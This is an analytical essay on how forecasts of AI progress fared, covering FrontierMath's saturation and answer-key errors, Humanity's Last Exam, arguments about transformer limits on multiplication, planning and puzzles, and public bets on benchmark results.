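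Jay Pantone of Marquette University wrote the last problem to be solved. GPT-6 Astra solved it in September 2026, and 量子位 reports that Epoch AI then declared Tier 4 saturated, 14 months after its launch. Pantone said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. This partly answers the worry about engineer's induction, at least for the hardest problem.

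Models had now solved every problem in the corrected Tier 4 at least once. Any problem that won the Berkeley award for its staying power has therefore been solved too, unless it was among the seven that Epoch AI withdrew in June. Pak's forecast was not literally wrong, since a problem solved in one year is also solved within five and "might not" rules out nothing, but it was far off as a guide to what would happen. The same is true of Epoch AI's "decades." Even Naskręcki was too cautious, since saturation by his own definition took nine months.

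Whether the test was saturated depends on the definition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives Astra's score as 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems left after the corrections. In the same table, the fifth-best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.2%. Akhtar and colleagues use an index that compares the best model with the fifth-best. For these scores it would be about 0.18, far below the 0.7 they class as high. So in September the test could still separate a leading model from a slightly older one, although it could no longer measure much improvement at the top.

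### Errors in 42% of the problems

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. OpenAI found more errors than that while testing its models. Epoch AI then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 search for mistakes, and mathematicians reviewed the results. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the models had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

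The corrected version came out a month later. Epoch AI fixed 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 147, or 42%. In Tier 4, it fixed 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical and reports that all scores rose, while the ranking of models stayed much the same.

These errors change the meaning of the October 2025 analysis. Models had never solved 125 of the 290 private problems. If a third of the 290 had fatal errors, and no model ever matched a wrong stored answer by repeating the author's mistake, then about 97 of those 125 were impossible to get right. The true number is probably smaller, because models do sometimes match a wrong answer. But errors in the answer key probably explain a large part of what looked like the limit of AI's ability, and several of the ten problems that GPT-5 failed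 100 more times may have had no correct answer on file.

The errors also made the benchmark look further from being solved than it was. A perfect model might have scored only about two-thirds on the original problems, so GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% was closer to the maximum than it seemed. Part of the jump from 50% to 87% within about three months therefore came from the corrections rather than from progress in AI.

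The corrections could also be biased in the models' favour. A search led by models will tend to find errors that lower models' scores and miss errors that raise them, and removing problems can make a benchmark easier. Mathematicians checked the corrections, which limits the first risk. The second matters little for Tier 4. If all seven removed problems counted as failures, Astra would have solved 40 of 48, or 83%, and that result would still have come long before anyone had predicted.

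### OpenAI's access

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to much of it. For the original version, it had the text of all 290 private problems in the first three tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions. Epoch AI withheld the rest. A sceptic could therefore say that OpenAI had trained its models on the questions.

The withheld problems make it possible to check. Epoch AI compared GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the two parts:

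| | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. In Tier 4, the model did better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen, which is the opposite of what a sceptic would expect. GPT-5 Pro had shown the same pattern a few months earlier. Five of the eight problems it had solved were among the 20 withheld ones, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

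The check is weaker for the first three tiers, where Epoch AI withheld the solutions but not the questions. A company that has only the questions can still have a model attempt each one many times, treat the most common answer as correct, and train on it. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but the 42% score can't rule it out as the Tier 4 result can.

The best evidence is that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led on all four tiers in June 2026, even though Anthropic had no access because OpenAI's was exclusive. However much access helped OpenAI, models could clearly reach nearly 90% without it.

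### Humanity's Last Exam

Unlike FrontierMath, which covers only mathematics, Humanity's Last Exam has expert-written questions from many academic subjects. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released it in early 2025. Its makers wrote that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of that year, although the exam's name suggests that no harder one could follow it.

In September 2026, OpenAI listed four scores on the exam, all for models with access to tools: 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 63.6% for Claude Opus 5, 63.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5 was public in June, so the makers' date was too early by about six months at most. Scores without tools would probably be lower, and the makers committed to very little by writing "plausibly". Still, as a rough guide to the next year or two, their forecast was much better than the exam's name, and better than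 any of the mathematicians' comments about Tier 4 except perhaps Naskręcki's.

Models came closer to solving the benchmark that was expected to last longer. In the same table, Astra scores 97.6% on Tier 4's research problems, which were supposed to last for years or decades, but little more than half on the exam, whose makers expected models to pass 50% almost immediately. The models also rank differently on the two benchmarks. Astra is about ten points ahead of Fable 5.1 on Tier 4 and about eight points behind it on the exam.

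This may be partly because mathematics is unusually easy to practise, since a computer can check the answers and a model can test its ideas by running code. An obscure question in another subject may depend on a fact that only a few specialists know and that can't be calculated. Wrong answers in the exam's key could also be lowering scores, as they did in FrontierMath. If so, the remaining 35 points are a poor measure of how much longer the exam will stay unsolved.

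## Arguments that language models could not pass certain tests

Most of the mathematicians who expected FrontierMath to last were judging by how hard its problems looked. Other researchers argued, based on how language models work or on experiments showing where they fail, that the method itself could not do some tasks. Early examples were the claim that a system could not use text statistics to work out what a pronoun refers to, and Chollet's argument that a system can't solve new puzzles with stored knowledge. Such claims are easier to check than a hunch because whoever makes one has to say which systems it covers and why they should fail.

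### Answering in one pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks built from a stack of layers. Each layer processes every word of the input at once and passes its results to the next layer. A model with 100 layers therefore does 100 rounds of computation before it produces a word, however long the question is.

Some problems need more rounds of computation as they get longer. Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone keeps swapping two of them. A person would find the final order by following the swaps one at a time. Combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, is faster, but it still takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. A transformer has the same number of layers in both cases, so it should fail on a long enough list. Nobody has proved this, but it follows from a widely believed conjecture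 in computer science.

A model that writes out its working can get around the limit. Each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so it can write down the order of the cups after every swap and then has only one more swap to work out. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, calculated how much this helps. Their central result is

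TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)),

where n is the length of the input. If a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve a problem in about t(n) steps, then some transformer can solve it by writing t(n) tokens before it answers. What a transformer can do depends on how many it writes:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only a fairly small class of problems, which probably excludes the cups |
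| About log n | At most slightly more, with no known practical example |
| Proportional to n | Also any task of tracking a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly what an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n |

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by a different proof. These results cover what some transformer could do with ideal settings, which training may never find. The number of tokens needed may also be too large to be practical.

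In *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters*, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that planning was not something models like GPT-4 "will ever be able to do", no matter how big they got or how intensely people trained them, because their feedforward architecture could not iterate. This goes much further than the theory allows. Such a model cannot iterate within a single pass, but it can do so over several passes, without a new architecture, by writing out a plan, taking that text as input and revising it.

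Douglas Hofstadter, whose warning about the Winograd challenge had proved right, saw these networks the same way but drew a different conclusion. In a June 2023 interview, excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter Changes His Mind on Deep Learning and AI*, he said he would never have expected deep thinking from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, and that this "just shows that I'm naive". Readers replied that the signals do loop back, because the network reads the text it has already produced, although how much information this carries is disputed.

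### Multiplication

Long multiplication is a good test of written steps because each step is easy and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. To work out 7 × 49, one multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes the 3 and carries the 6, then multiplies 7 by 4 and adds the 6 to get 34, which makes the answer 343.

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and that accuracy dropped to near zero as the numbers grew. They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it on examples with every step written out produced the same pattern. They also continued one run long after its scores had levelled off, at a cost of $50,000, in case a general method emerged late, but it didn't help.

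When the model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size it had not been trained on, 82.3% of its correct answers had at least one mistake in the working. Dziri and colleagues concluded that models were mostly matching patterns from their training data. They wrote that producing text one word at a time was a "fundamental challenge" that telling a model to work step by step could not resolve.

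This seems to contradict Merrill and Sabharwal, but Dziri and colleagues accepted that a transformer could in principle carry out all their tasks. Their theoretical argument was about errors. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability ε, and a model that has gone wrong gets back to the right value with probability at most c. The chance sₙ of being right after n steps then satisfies

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c) · sₙ₋₁ + c,

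and for long problems this puts a ceiling on accuracy that approaches c / (c + ε). With an error rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 0.1%, the ceiling is about 9%.

The proof is sound, but training can change both the error rate and the recovery rate, c. If a model repairs half its mistakes at the next step, the same 1% error rate gives an accuracy ceiling of 98%. Dziri and colleagues assumed c was tiny because they thought of recovery as luck, where a wrong intermediate value happens to lead to the right result. Reasoning models can also recover by going back over their working and correcting it.

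Even a model that never recovers from an error will get further before failing if it makes fewer errors, as in the earlier example of a 20-step proof. A rough calculation can treat a three-digit by three-digit multiplication as nine one-digit products and ignore the additions. GPT-4's 59% then implies that it got about 94% of the products right. A model that got 99.6% of them right would solve about 90% of five-digit by five-digit problems, but only about 20% of twenty-digit by twenty-digit ones. So the argument guarantees failure at some length, but a benchmark has a fixed length, and forecasters could not tell from the proof whether the next model would fail before or after reaching it.

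### Blocksworld

Planning is another task in which one bad step ruins everything after it. In Blocksworld, an old planning problem, a hand has to rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order, holding one block at a time and picking up only blocks with nothing on top of them. In *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, a model is given these rules in plain English and has to produce a list of moves.

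In 2023 the group published two papers with the main title *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*. The February paper gives a preliminary human score of 78% on problems with at most five blocks, which mostly needed no more than eight moves. In the May paper, GPT-4 solved about 34% of problems. The group also tested models on Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but gives the actions and conditions misleading names, and scores were close to zero.

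The drop was more informative than the low score. The disguise doesn't change the problem's logic, so a system that worked from the rules alone should do equally well on both versions. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, does equally well, and solved all 600 disguised problems in about a quarter of a second each. GPT-4 was apparently relying on what words such as "stack" usually mean.

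Then OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The group's paper on them, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), reports that an o1 model solved 247 of the 600 disguised problems when given one worked example, taking an average of 82 seconds per problem. It solved 224 with randomised names and no example. The model was still much worse and slower than Fast Downward, but no earlier language model had come close to these scores.

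A year later, the gap between language models and conventional planners was much smaller. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) used tasks from a 2023 planning competition and gave the conventional programs 30 minutes per task. GPT-5 solved 205 tasks, about as many as LAMA, a strong conventional planner, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 233. GPT-4.1, an older model, solved 20 of the ordinary tasks and none of the disguised ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 of the disguised tasks.

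This is good evidence that the newest models can plan from rules without help from familiar words, though the tasks may have suited them. The models did best where the same pattern of actions repeats, and three of them solved all 45 tasks in one such group. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) also points to a simple structure in Blocksworld, where each stack is a separate branch starting at the table and the planner rebuilds the target from the bottom up. The same paper says GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reached parity with LAMA, but this overstates Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance, since it solved only 161 tasks.

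Scores still depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. In *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025), whose tables now include 2026 models, GPT-6 Sol scored at or near the maximum on most measures when the prompt stated the Blocksworld problem in a formal planning language. When the prompt gave a single worked example instead, the model scored close to zero on most of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost exactly the same low scores, which suggests a problem with the prompt or the scoring.

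### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, researchers at Apple made a similar argument about reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on four puzzles that they could make gradually larger. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

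With reasoning switched on, Claude was nearly perfect at five disks, which take 31 moves, but began to fail at about eight, which take 255. On each puzzle, every reasoning model's accuracy fell to near zero at some size. As the models approached that size, they also began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, although they had plenty of their 64,000-token budget left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, welcomed the result in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, as bad news for anyone hoping that reasoning models would get the technology back on track.

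Several objections followed within weeks. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models did very well on the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi when asked for a short program that prints the moves. The program took far fewer tokens than listing all 32,767 moves would have. But it is a textbook exercise that the models must have seen many times. Shojaee and colleagues had found that models failed to carry out a known method, and writing the method down does not show that a model can follow it.

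The comment's better point is that a long solution is not necessarily a hard one. Moves in the Tower of Hanoi are almost automatic, which helps explain why Claude could make about 100 correct moves there but only four in River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying people across a river when some can't be left with certain others. Shojaee and colleagues suggested instead that the models had probably seen few of the larger River Crossing puzzles, which are rare online.

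Output limits explain some of the failures but not the collapse at eight disks. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for eight disks would take about 2,600 tokens and one for 12 disks about 41,000, while one for 13 would exceed the budget. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the puzzle with up to eight disks, and no answer was cut off.

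*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution, which is a more serious flaw. Under the rules, a three-person boat cannot get six or more pairs across, so a perfect solver would have scored zero on those puzzles, and the results for them are invalid. But Claude also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

The experiment therefore did find a real weakness in carrying out long procedures, and researchers were still working on it in 2026. *LEAD* (March 2026) tests models on the Tower of Hanoi, with the best strategy supplied in the prompt and no tools allowed. It compares models given the whole history with models given only the current position and asked for one move at a time. Its subtitle calls the problem a "no-recovery bottleneck", which corresponds to the small c in *Faith and Fate*, a low chance of recovering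 from an error.

The broader conclusion of Shojaee and colleagues, that reasoning models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning, has held up badly. Their four puzzles included Blocksworld. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on disguised planning tasks and GPT-6 Astra's on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are direct evidence against that conclusion. The first strong contrary evidence came a month after the Apple paper, when two language models reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad.

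### Single questions

Other claims about the method rested on one or a few examples. In a 2022 podcast interview, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object moves too, but he believed no text in the world explains this. He concluded that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT 5000", was "never going to learn about this".

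Chatbots now answer his question easily, but this is weak evidence against his claim because the interview transcript contains the answer. A better objection is that a model doesn't need to have read about this particular scene, since it can combine what it has read about plates on trays and passengers on trains. The car wash pairs tested unstated physical facts of this kind with new questions, and the best model did as well as people. But some current models also learn from images, so their successes don't show what a model can learn from text alone.

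In the same year, Hofstadter's *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* included nonsense questions that he and his colleague David Bender had put to GPT-3. Asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, GPT-3 answered 13 October 2017. It also answered that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless" and concluded that there were no concepts behind its answers.

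Readers of the blog post *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* discussed at length whether this followed. One compared GPT-3 to a student who assumes that every exam question has an answer and makes one up. If the questions were all in one session, the first silly reply would also have made the next more likely, since GPT-3 continues whatever text it is given. Readers also reported that GPT-3 often answered "yo be real" to nonsense when told that it could, but that it gave the same answer to a question about President Harding's great-grandparents, who certainly existed. Ernest Davis, who helped propose the Winograd challenge, found similar mistakes. GPT-3 correctly dismissed his question about the Prophet Amos's pet lobster, but answered "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet.

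One reader defended Hofstadter by arguing that a warning makes nonsense questions much easier to detect. Suppose a model starts by giving a question a 1 in 10,000 chance of being nonsense. To become 80% sure that it is, the model needs evidence about 40,000 times more likely to appear in a nonsense question than in a sensible one. If the prompt warns that some questions are nonsense and the starting chance rises to one in three, evidence eight times more likely is enough. An odd pair of words could provide that without the model understanding the question. This is a good reason not to count the "yo be real" answers as a refutation. But another reader reported that ChatGPT, released by OpenAI that November, handled the questions without any warning.

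These exchanges show why one failed prompt is weak evidence of a limit. A model that answers correctly nine times out of ten still fails sometimes, and a critic can publish one of those failures. At the usual 5% significance threshold, a single failure is compatible with a success rate as high as 95%. A hundred independent failures in a row would lower that upper limit to about 3%, but only for the wording, model and harness tested.

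Davis and Marcus ran 157 tests on about 80 examples for a 2020 article on GPT-3. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, a success rate of 45%. That rate is much more informative about the model than a list of its worst replies, and it provides a baseline for later models. In *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who took the other side of the argument, gave a newer model questions that Marcus had used against GPT-2. He added a similar question each time in case OpenAI had trained the model on the published ones.

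### Which models the claims covered

Critics often reply that they were talking about plain language models, and that the later successes came from new training, tools or search. This is a fair defence if they limited their claims to plain language models before those successes.

Merrill and Sabharwal specified that their limits apply to a transformer that writes nothing before answering, and they showed in the same paper how writing removes those limits. LeCun said clearly that he meant training on text alone, and in the same interview he expected that learning from video could give machines some physical common sense. Hofstadter allowed that networks with sight, hearing and physical actions might one day recognise absurd questions. This exception does little to defend his claim, because ChatGPT reportedly recognised such questions while it was still a text model.

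*Faith and Fate* is a mixed case. In 2023, before reasoning models existed, Dziri and colleagues limited part of their claim to transformers "out-of-the-box" and recommended adding planning modules or ways for models to refine their answers. They trained their models only to imitate examples, so their experiments don't cover models that learn by trial and error. But they wrote that their proofs applied in general to models that generate text word by word, which reasoning models still do.

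Kambhampati's group distinguished language models from "large reasoning models" in September 2024, after o1 was released. This was before any model matched the conventional planners, but too late to count as a condition stated in advance for the 2023 papers. The narrower claim, limited to models without extended reasoning, still has good support, since GPT-4.1, a 2025 model of that kind, solved none of the disguised tasks.

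Newport can't use this defence, because he explicitly said that more intense training would make no difference. It doesn't work for Shojaee and colleagues or for Marcus either, because their claims were already about reasoning models. They could fairly reject the program that solved 15 disks, because the test was to carry out the moves, but the planning results came from the kind of model they had said was failing.

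## Bets on benchmark results

Critics of AI sometimes narrow a claim after a model has done what they said it couldn't. A bet makes this harder, because both sides have to agree in advance on the criteria for success, the deadline and the judge, and the loser pays. But bets are rare, and bettors choose their own subjects and opponents, so a list of bets is not a fair sample of expert opinion.

A stake also reveals less about a bettor's beliefs than it seems to. Someone who risks r dollars to win w dollars breaks even if the chance of winning is

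r / (r + w).

A bet at even odds breaks even on average if the chance of winning is 50%. Someone who risks $500 to win $1,500 needs only a 25% chance to break even, so they can sensibly take the bet even if they think they will probably lose.

### Seven conditions

In April 2022 a widely read blog post gave a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. The researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this was much too high. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven achievements and bet that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026, at even odds, or by the start of 2030, at 3:1 in their favour. Barnett later found fault with almost all of the list.

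| Condition | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects | Guessing alone gets 25%, and scores were on course for 90% within a few years |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
| Over 80% on the competition problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one attempt each | The benchmark's checks accepted some incorrect programs |
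| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Probably easier than he had believed |
| A training run with $1 billion of hardware or over 10³⁰ calculations | The existing trend would get there in time |
| A robot that loads and empties a dishwasher at nearly human speed | Probably still a good prediction |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving software | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

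The bet was riskier than it looked, because at least six of the seven conditions had to fail. If each has the same chance q of being met, independently of the others, the chance that at most one is met is

(1 − q)⁷ + 7q(1 − q)⁶.

This probability is 85% if q is 10%, 58% if q is 20%, and 33% if q is 30%. Someone could therefore think each achievement unlikely and still expect to lose the bet at even odds. The conditions were not independent, since one strong model could meet several of them, and this correlation would have improved Barnett and Besiroglu's odds if q was 30%.

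Two people accepted the offer. Tomás B. bet $500 against Barnett's $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against Barnett's $500 on the 2030 version. Barnett said at the time that he would probably lose to Helm-Burger but that the odds made the bet worthwhile. Some readers had taken the offer as an argument that AI progress would be slow. Others pointed out that someone who believed the post's 30% figure had no reason to accept even odds. Barnett replied that his conditions fell well short of dangerous AI, so anyone who thought such AI might be near should think they were much more than 30% likely to be met.

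Minerva scored 50% on MATH in June 2022. Barnett downloaded the problems and found that many were simple exercises. He had relied on other people's descriptions of the benchmark, including those of its makers, who had called it difficult. Their overestimate of its difficulty therefore contributed to a second bad forecast. Barnett lowered his estimated chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, exactly the break-even points.

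Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded in December 2023. Both did so before two of the bet's conditions had been met. In February 2025, the prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* still put their chance of winning at 8%. The olympiad gold in July 2025 removed most of the remaining doubt that they would lose, because researchers already regarded MATH as effectively solved.

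The loss changed Barnett's broader views less than one might expect. His median date for AI that does very well on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025 over two years. For AI that radically changes human life, it had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He still thought that regulation, war and other obstacles could stand between good benchmark scores and large effects on the world.

Readers also objected that money may be worth little to the winner of such a bet if AI has caused a catastrophe. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had already avoided this problem in a bet about the end of the world. Caplan paid first, and Yudkowsky has to pay him back with winnings if no such catastrophe happens by 2030.

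### Caplan's exams

Caplan also bet against Barnett, who this time expected fast progress. ChatGPT had just got a D on Caplan's labour economics midterm. In *AI Bet!* (January 2023), Caplan argued from the base rate of disappointment among new technologies, estimating that at least 95% are greatly oversold and deliver far too little. A reader replied that anyone who always predicts failure on these grounds will usually be right but will miss every technology that transforms the world. The 95% was also Caplan's own rough estimate, and it described hype in general, which is a poor guide to how fast exam scores improve.

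Under the bet, Caplan has to give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses by 30 January 2029, and the AI gets one attempt at each. Barnett wins $500 if it gets an A or A− on at least five, and otherwise Caplan wins $500. Barnett paid his stake in advance. Because Caplan writes and grades the exams, Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can replace an exam if it was flawed or the grading was unfair.

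About three months later, GPT-4 took the midterm that ChatGPT had nearly failed. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 out of 100, the fourth-highest score in the class and above the 60 needed for an A. It got only 3 out of 10 on a question about licensing car mechanics because it failed to apply basic supply and demand.

Caplan wrote that he had expected a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If an AI has probability p of getting an A on each exam, Barnett's chance of winning is

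6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶.

With Caplan's even mix, p is 0.5 and Barnett's chance of winning is 11%. After GPT-4's result on one exam, Caplan put his own chance at 10–15%, almost reversing the odds. That corresponds to a p of about 0.9. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote, but he did not concede.

Caplan also wondered whether GPT-4 had seen the answers in his earlier blog post, so he tried a newer exam on 3 April. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, again an A on his scale (Caplan, 2023, *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*). Barnett had graded the first exam himself and also given it an A, but he was not yet sure that GPT-4 could win the bet (*GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*).

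His caution was reasonable, because results varied widely between exams. *GPT-4 Fails Economics* reports that the model scored four points out of 90 on questions from final exams at the University of Rochester. GPT-4's A from Caplan showed that his forecast for his own exams was years too slow, but not that the model had mastered undergraduate economics. The bet formally remains open until 2029.

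### A fox wearing lipstick

In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image models would learn to combine objects correctly within three years. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut when the prompt asked for it on the fox. Alexander expected such problems to disappear after a few months of research. Vitor thought truly solving them was "AI-complete", meaning it would take something close to general intelligence.

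Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of the bet. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would draw ten images for each of five prompts, including a raven with a key in its mouth on a woman's shoulder and a llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle disagreements.

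| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 | Raters at Surge, a data-labelling company |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won |

Alexander declared victory in September 2022, three months into the bet, counting the cat, llama and basketball pictures as correct. Readers objected, and the raters at Surge accepted only the cat. In the llama picture, the bell looked more like a globe. In the basketball picture, the figure didn't look much like a farmer, and the setting didn't look much like a cathedral. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait for the deadline.

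People kept disagreeing about the details. Users of a prediction market had given a 62% chance that Surge would find a winner by the end of 2023, and some were furious when it didn't. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* credited Imagen 3 with four prompts, one more than Alexander did, based on only four images per prompt. Even the final ruling involved a judgement call, as Gwern accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

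The terms were also generous to the models. A model that draws a scene correctly 7% of the time has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that usually failed could still pass. ChatGPT 4o was clearly better than that, because it got all five right on its first attempt.

Alexander won, but by his count the models took about two and a half years to reach the threshold, not the few months he had originally guessed. Vitor had accepted the five prompts as a fair test, and if passing them required something close to general intelligence, the result would imply that 4o had it. He could still argue that nobody has truly solved the problem, since 4o failed when Alexander asked for a more complicated scene with a fox, a raven, a basketball and a newspaper.

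### One bit of credit

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky recorded probabilities for the International Mathematical Olympiad, without staking money, after a long argument in November 2021 about how suddenly AI would improve. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold at any of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky's figure was at least 16%, and Christiano treated it as exactly 16% when Yudkowsky didn't revise it.

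When AI won gold in July 2025, the outcome was one to which Yudkowsky had given twice the probability. By Bayes' rule, an observer who had trusted the two equally should multiply the odds by the ratio of the forecasts:

1 × (0.16 / 0.08) = 2.

Trust in Yudkowsky rises from 50% to 67%. Christiano called this one bit of credit, since a bit is a factor of two. Both men expected that no AI would win gold, so that result would have favoured Christiano by a ratio of only 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1, and raised trust in him to 52%.

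A factor of two is weak evidence. If one person says a coin always lands heads and another says it is fair, a single toss that lands heads favors the first person by the same factor. The factor also applies only to the two forecasters' skill at questions like this one. Neither had thought about the question for long, and Christiano described his number as an intuition about a field he had never worked in. He also wrote that both were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, so the result is only weak evidence about which of their broader theories of AI is right.

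Christiano originally wrote that a win should double the weight given to Yudkowsky. A reader thought a factor of 1.05 was more sensible, which would raise trust from 50% to only 51%. Christiano then moved his figure to a footnote and agreed that it was unreasonable as a general rule.

Neither forecast was good in absolute terms. Christiano's Brier score was 0.85 and Yudkowsky's was 0.71, far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. The result was more informative about AI itself, because Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

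Christiano had also given AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth, at one of the same olympiads under contest conditions. That forecast did better. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) notes that the gold-winning models of 2025 all failed the sixth problem. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem in 2024, but took far longer than the contest allows. An AI first earned full marks seven months after the period his forecast covered.

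The terms left some room for dispute. The prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* records confusion over whether the deadline was the 2025 olympiad or the end of that year. The winning models also fell short of the original Grand Challenge, which required formal proofs and an open-source system. Yudkowsky had said early on that he was predicting the technical ability, whether or not anyone published the system. Christiano confirmed that the market should resolve to yes, which settled the matter between them.

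Others did bet money on the olympiad. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* (azsantosk, 2023) describes a wager with Michael Vassar that explicitly allowed closed systems, so the secrecy of the 2025 models would not have disqualified them.

### Marcus's task lists

In May 2022 Elon Musk wrote that he expected artificial general intelligence by 2029. Gary Marcus offered to bet against it in an open letter called *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. He made five predictions, which The Next Web (2022) reprinted. The first was that in 2029 AI would not be able to watch a movie and explain accurately what is happening in it. The others concerned understanding novels, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing long programs without bugs, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that computers can check.

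Musk would have won if AI could do any three of the five tasks. Marcus first offered to bet $100,000, and other people raised the pool to $500,000, but Musk had not replied when Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) described the offer in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. In 2024 Musk predicted AI smarter than any single person by about the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet again, and an investor proposed raising the stake to $10 million, according to Marcus in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. That would have been a good bet for Marcus, since *2025 in AI predictions* rates Musk's forecast "mostly false", though it adds that AI's uneven abilities make the forecast hard to judge.

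Marcus found an opponent on 30 December 2024, when Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet that AI would be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets the stakes at $20,000 from Brundage against $2,000 from Marcus, with the loser's money going to a charity the winner chooses. Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave him a 17% chance in January 2025.

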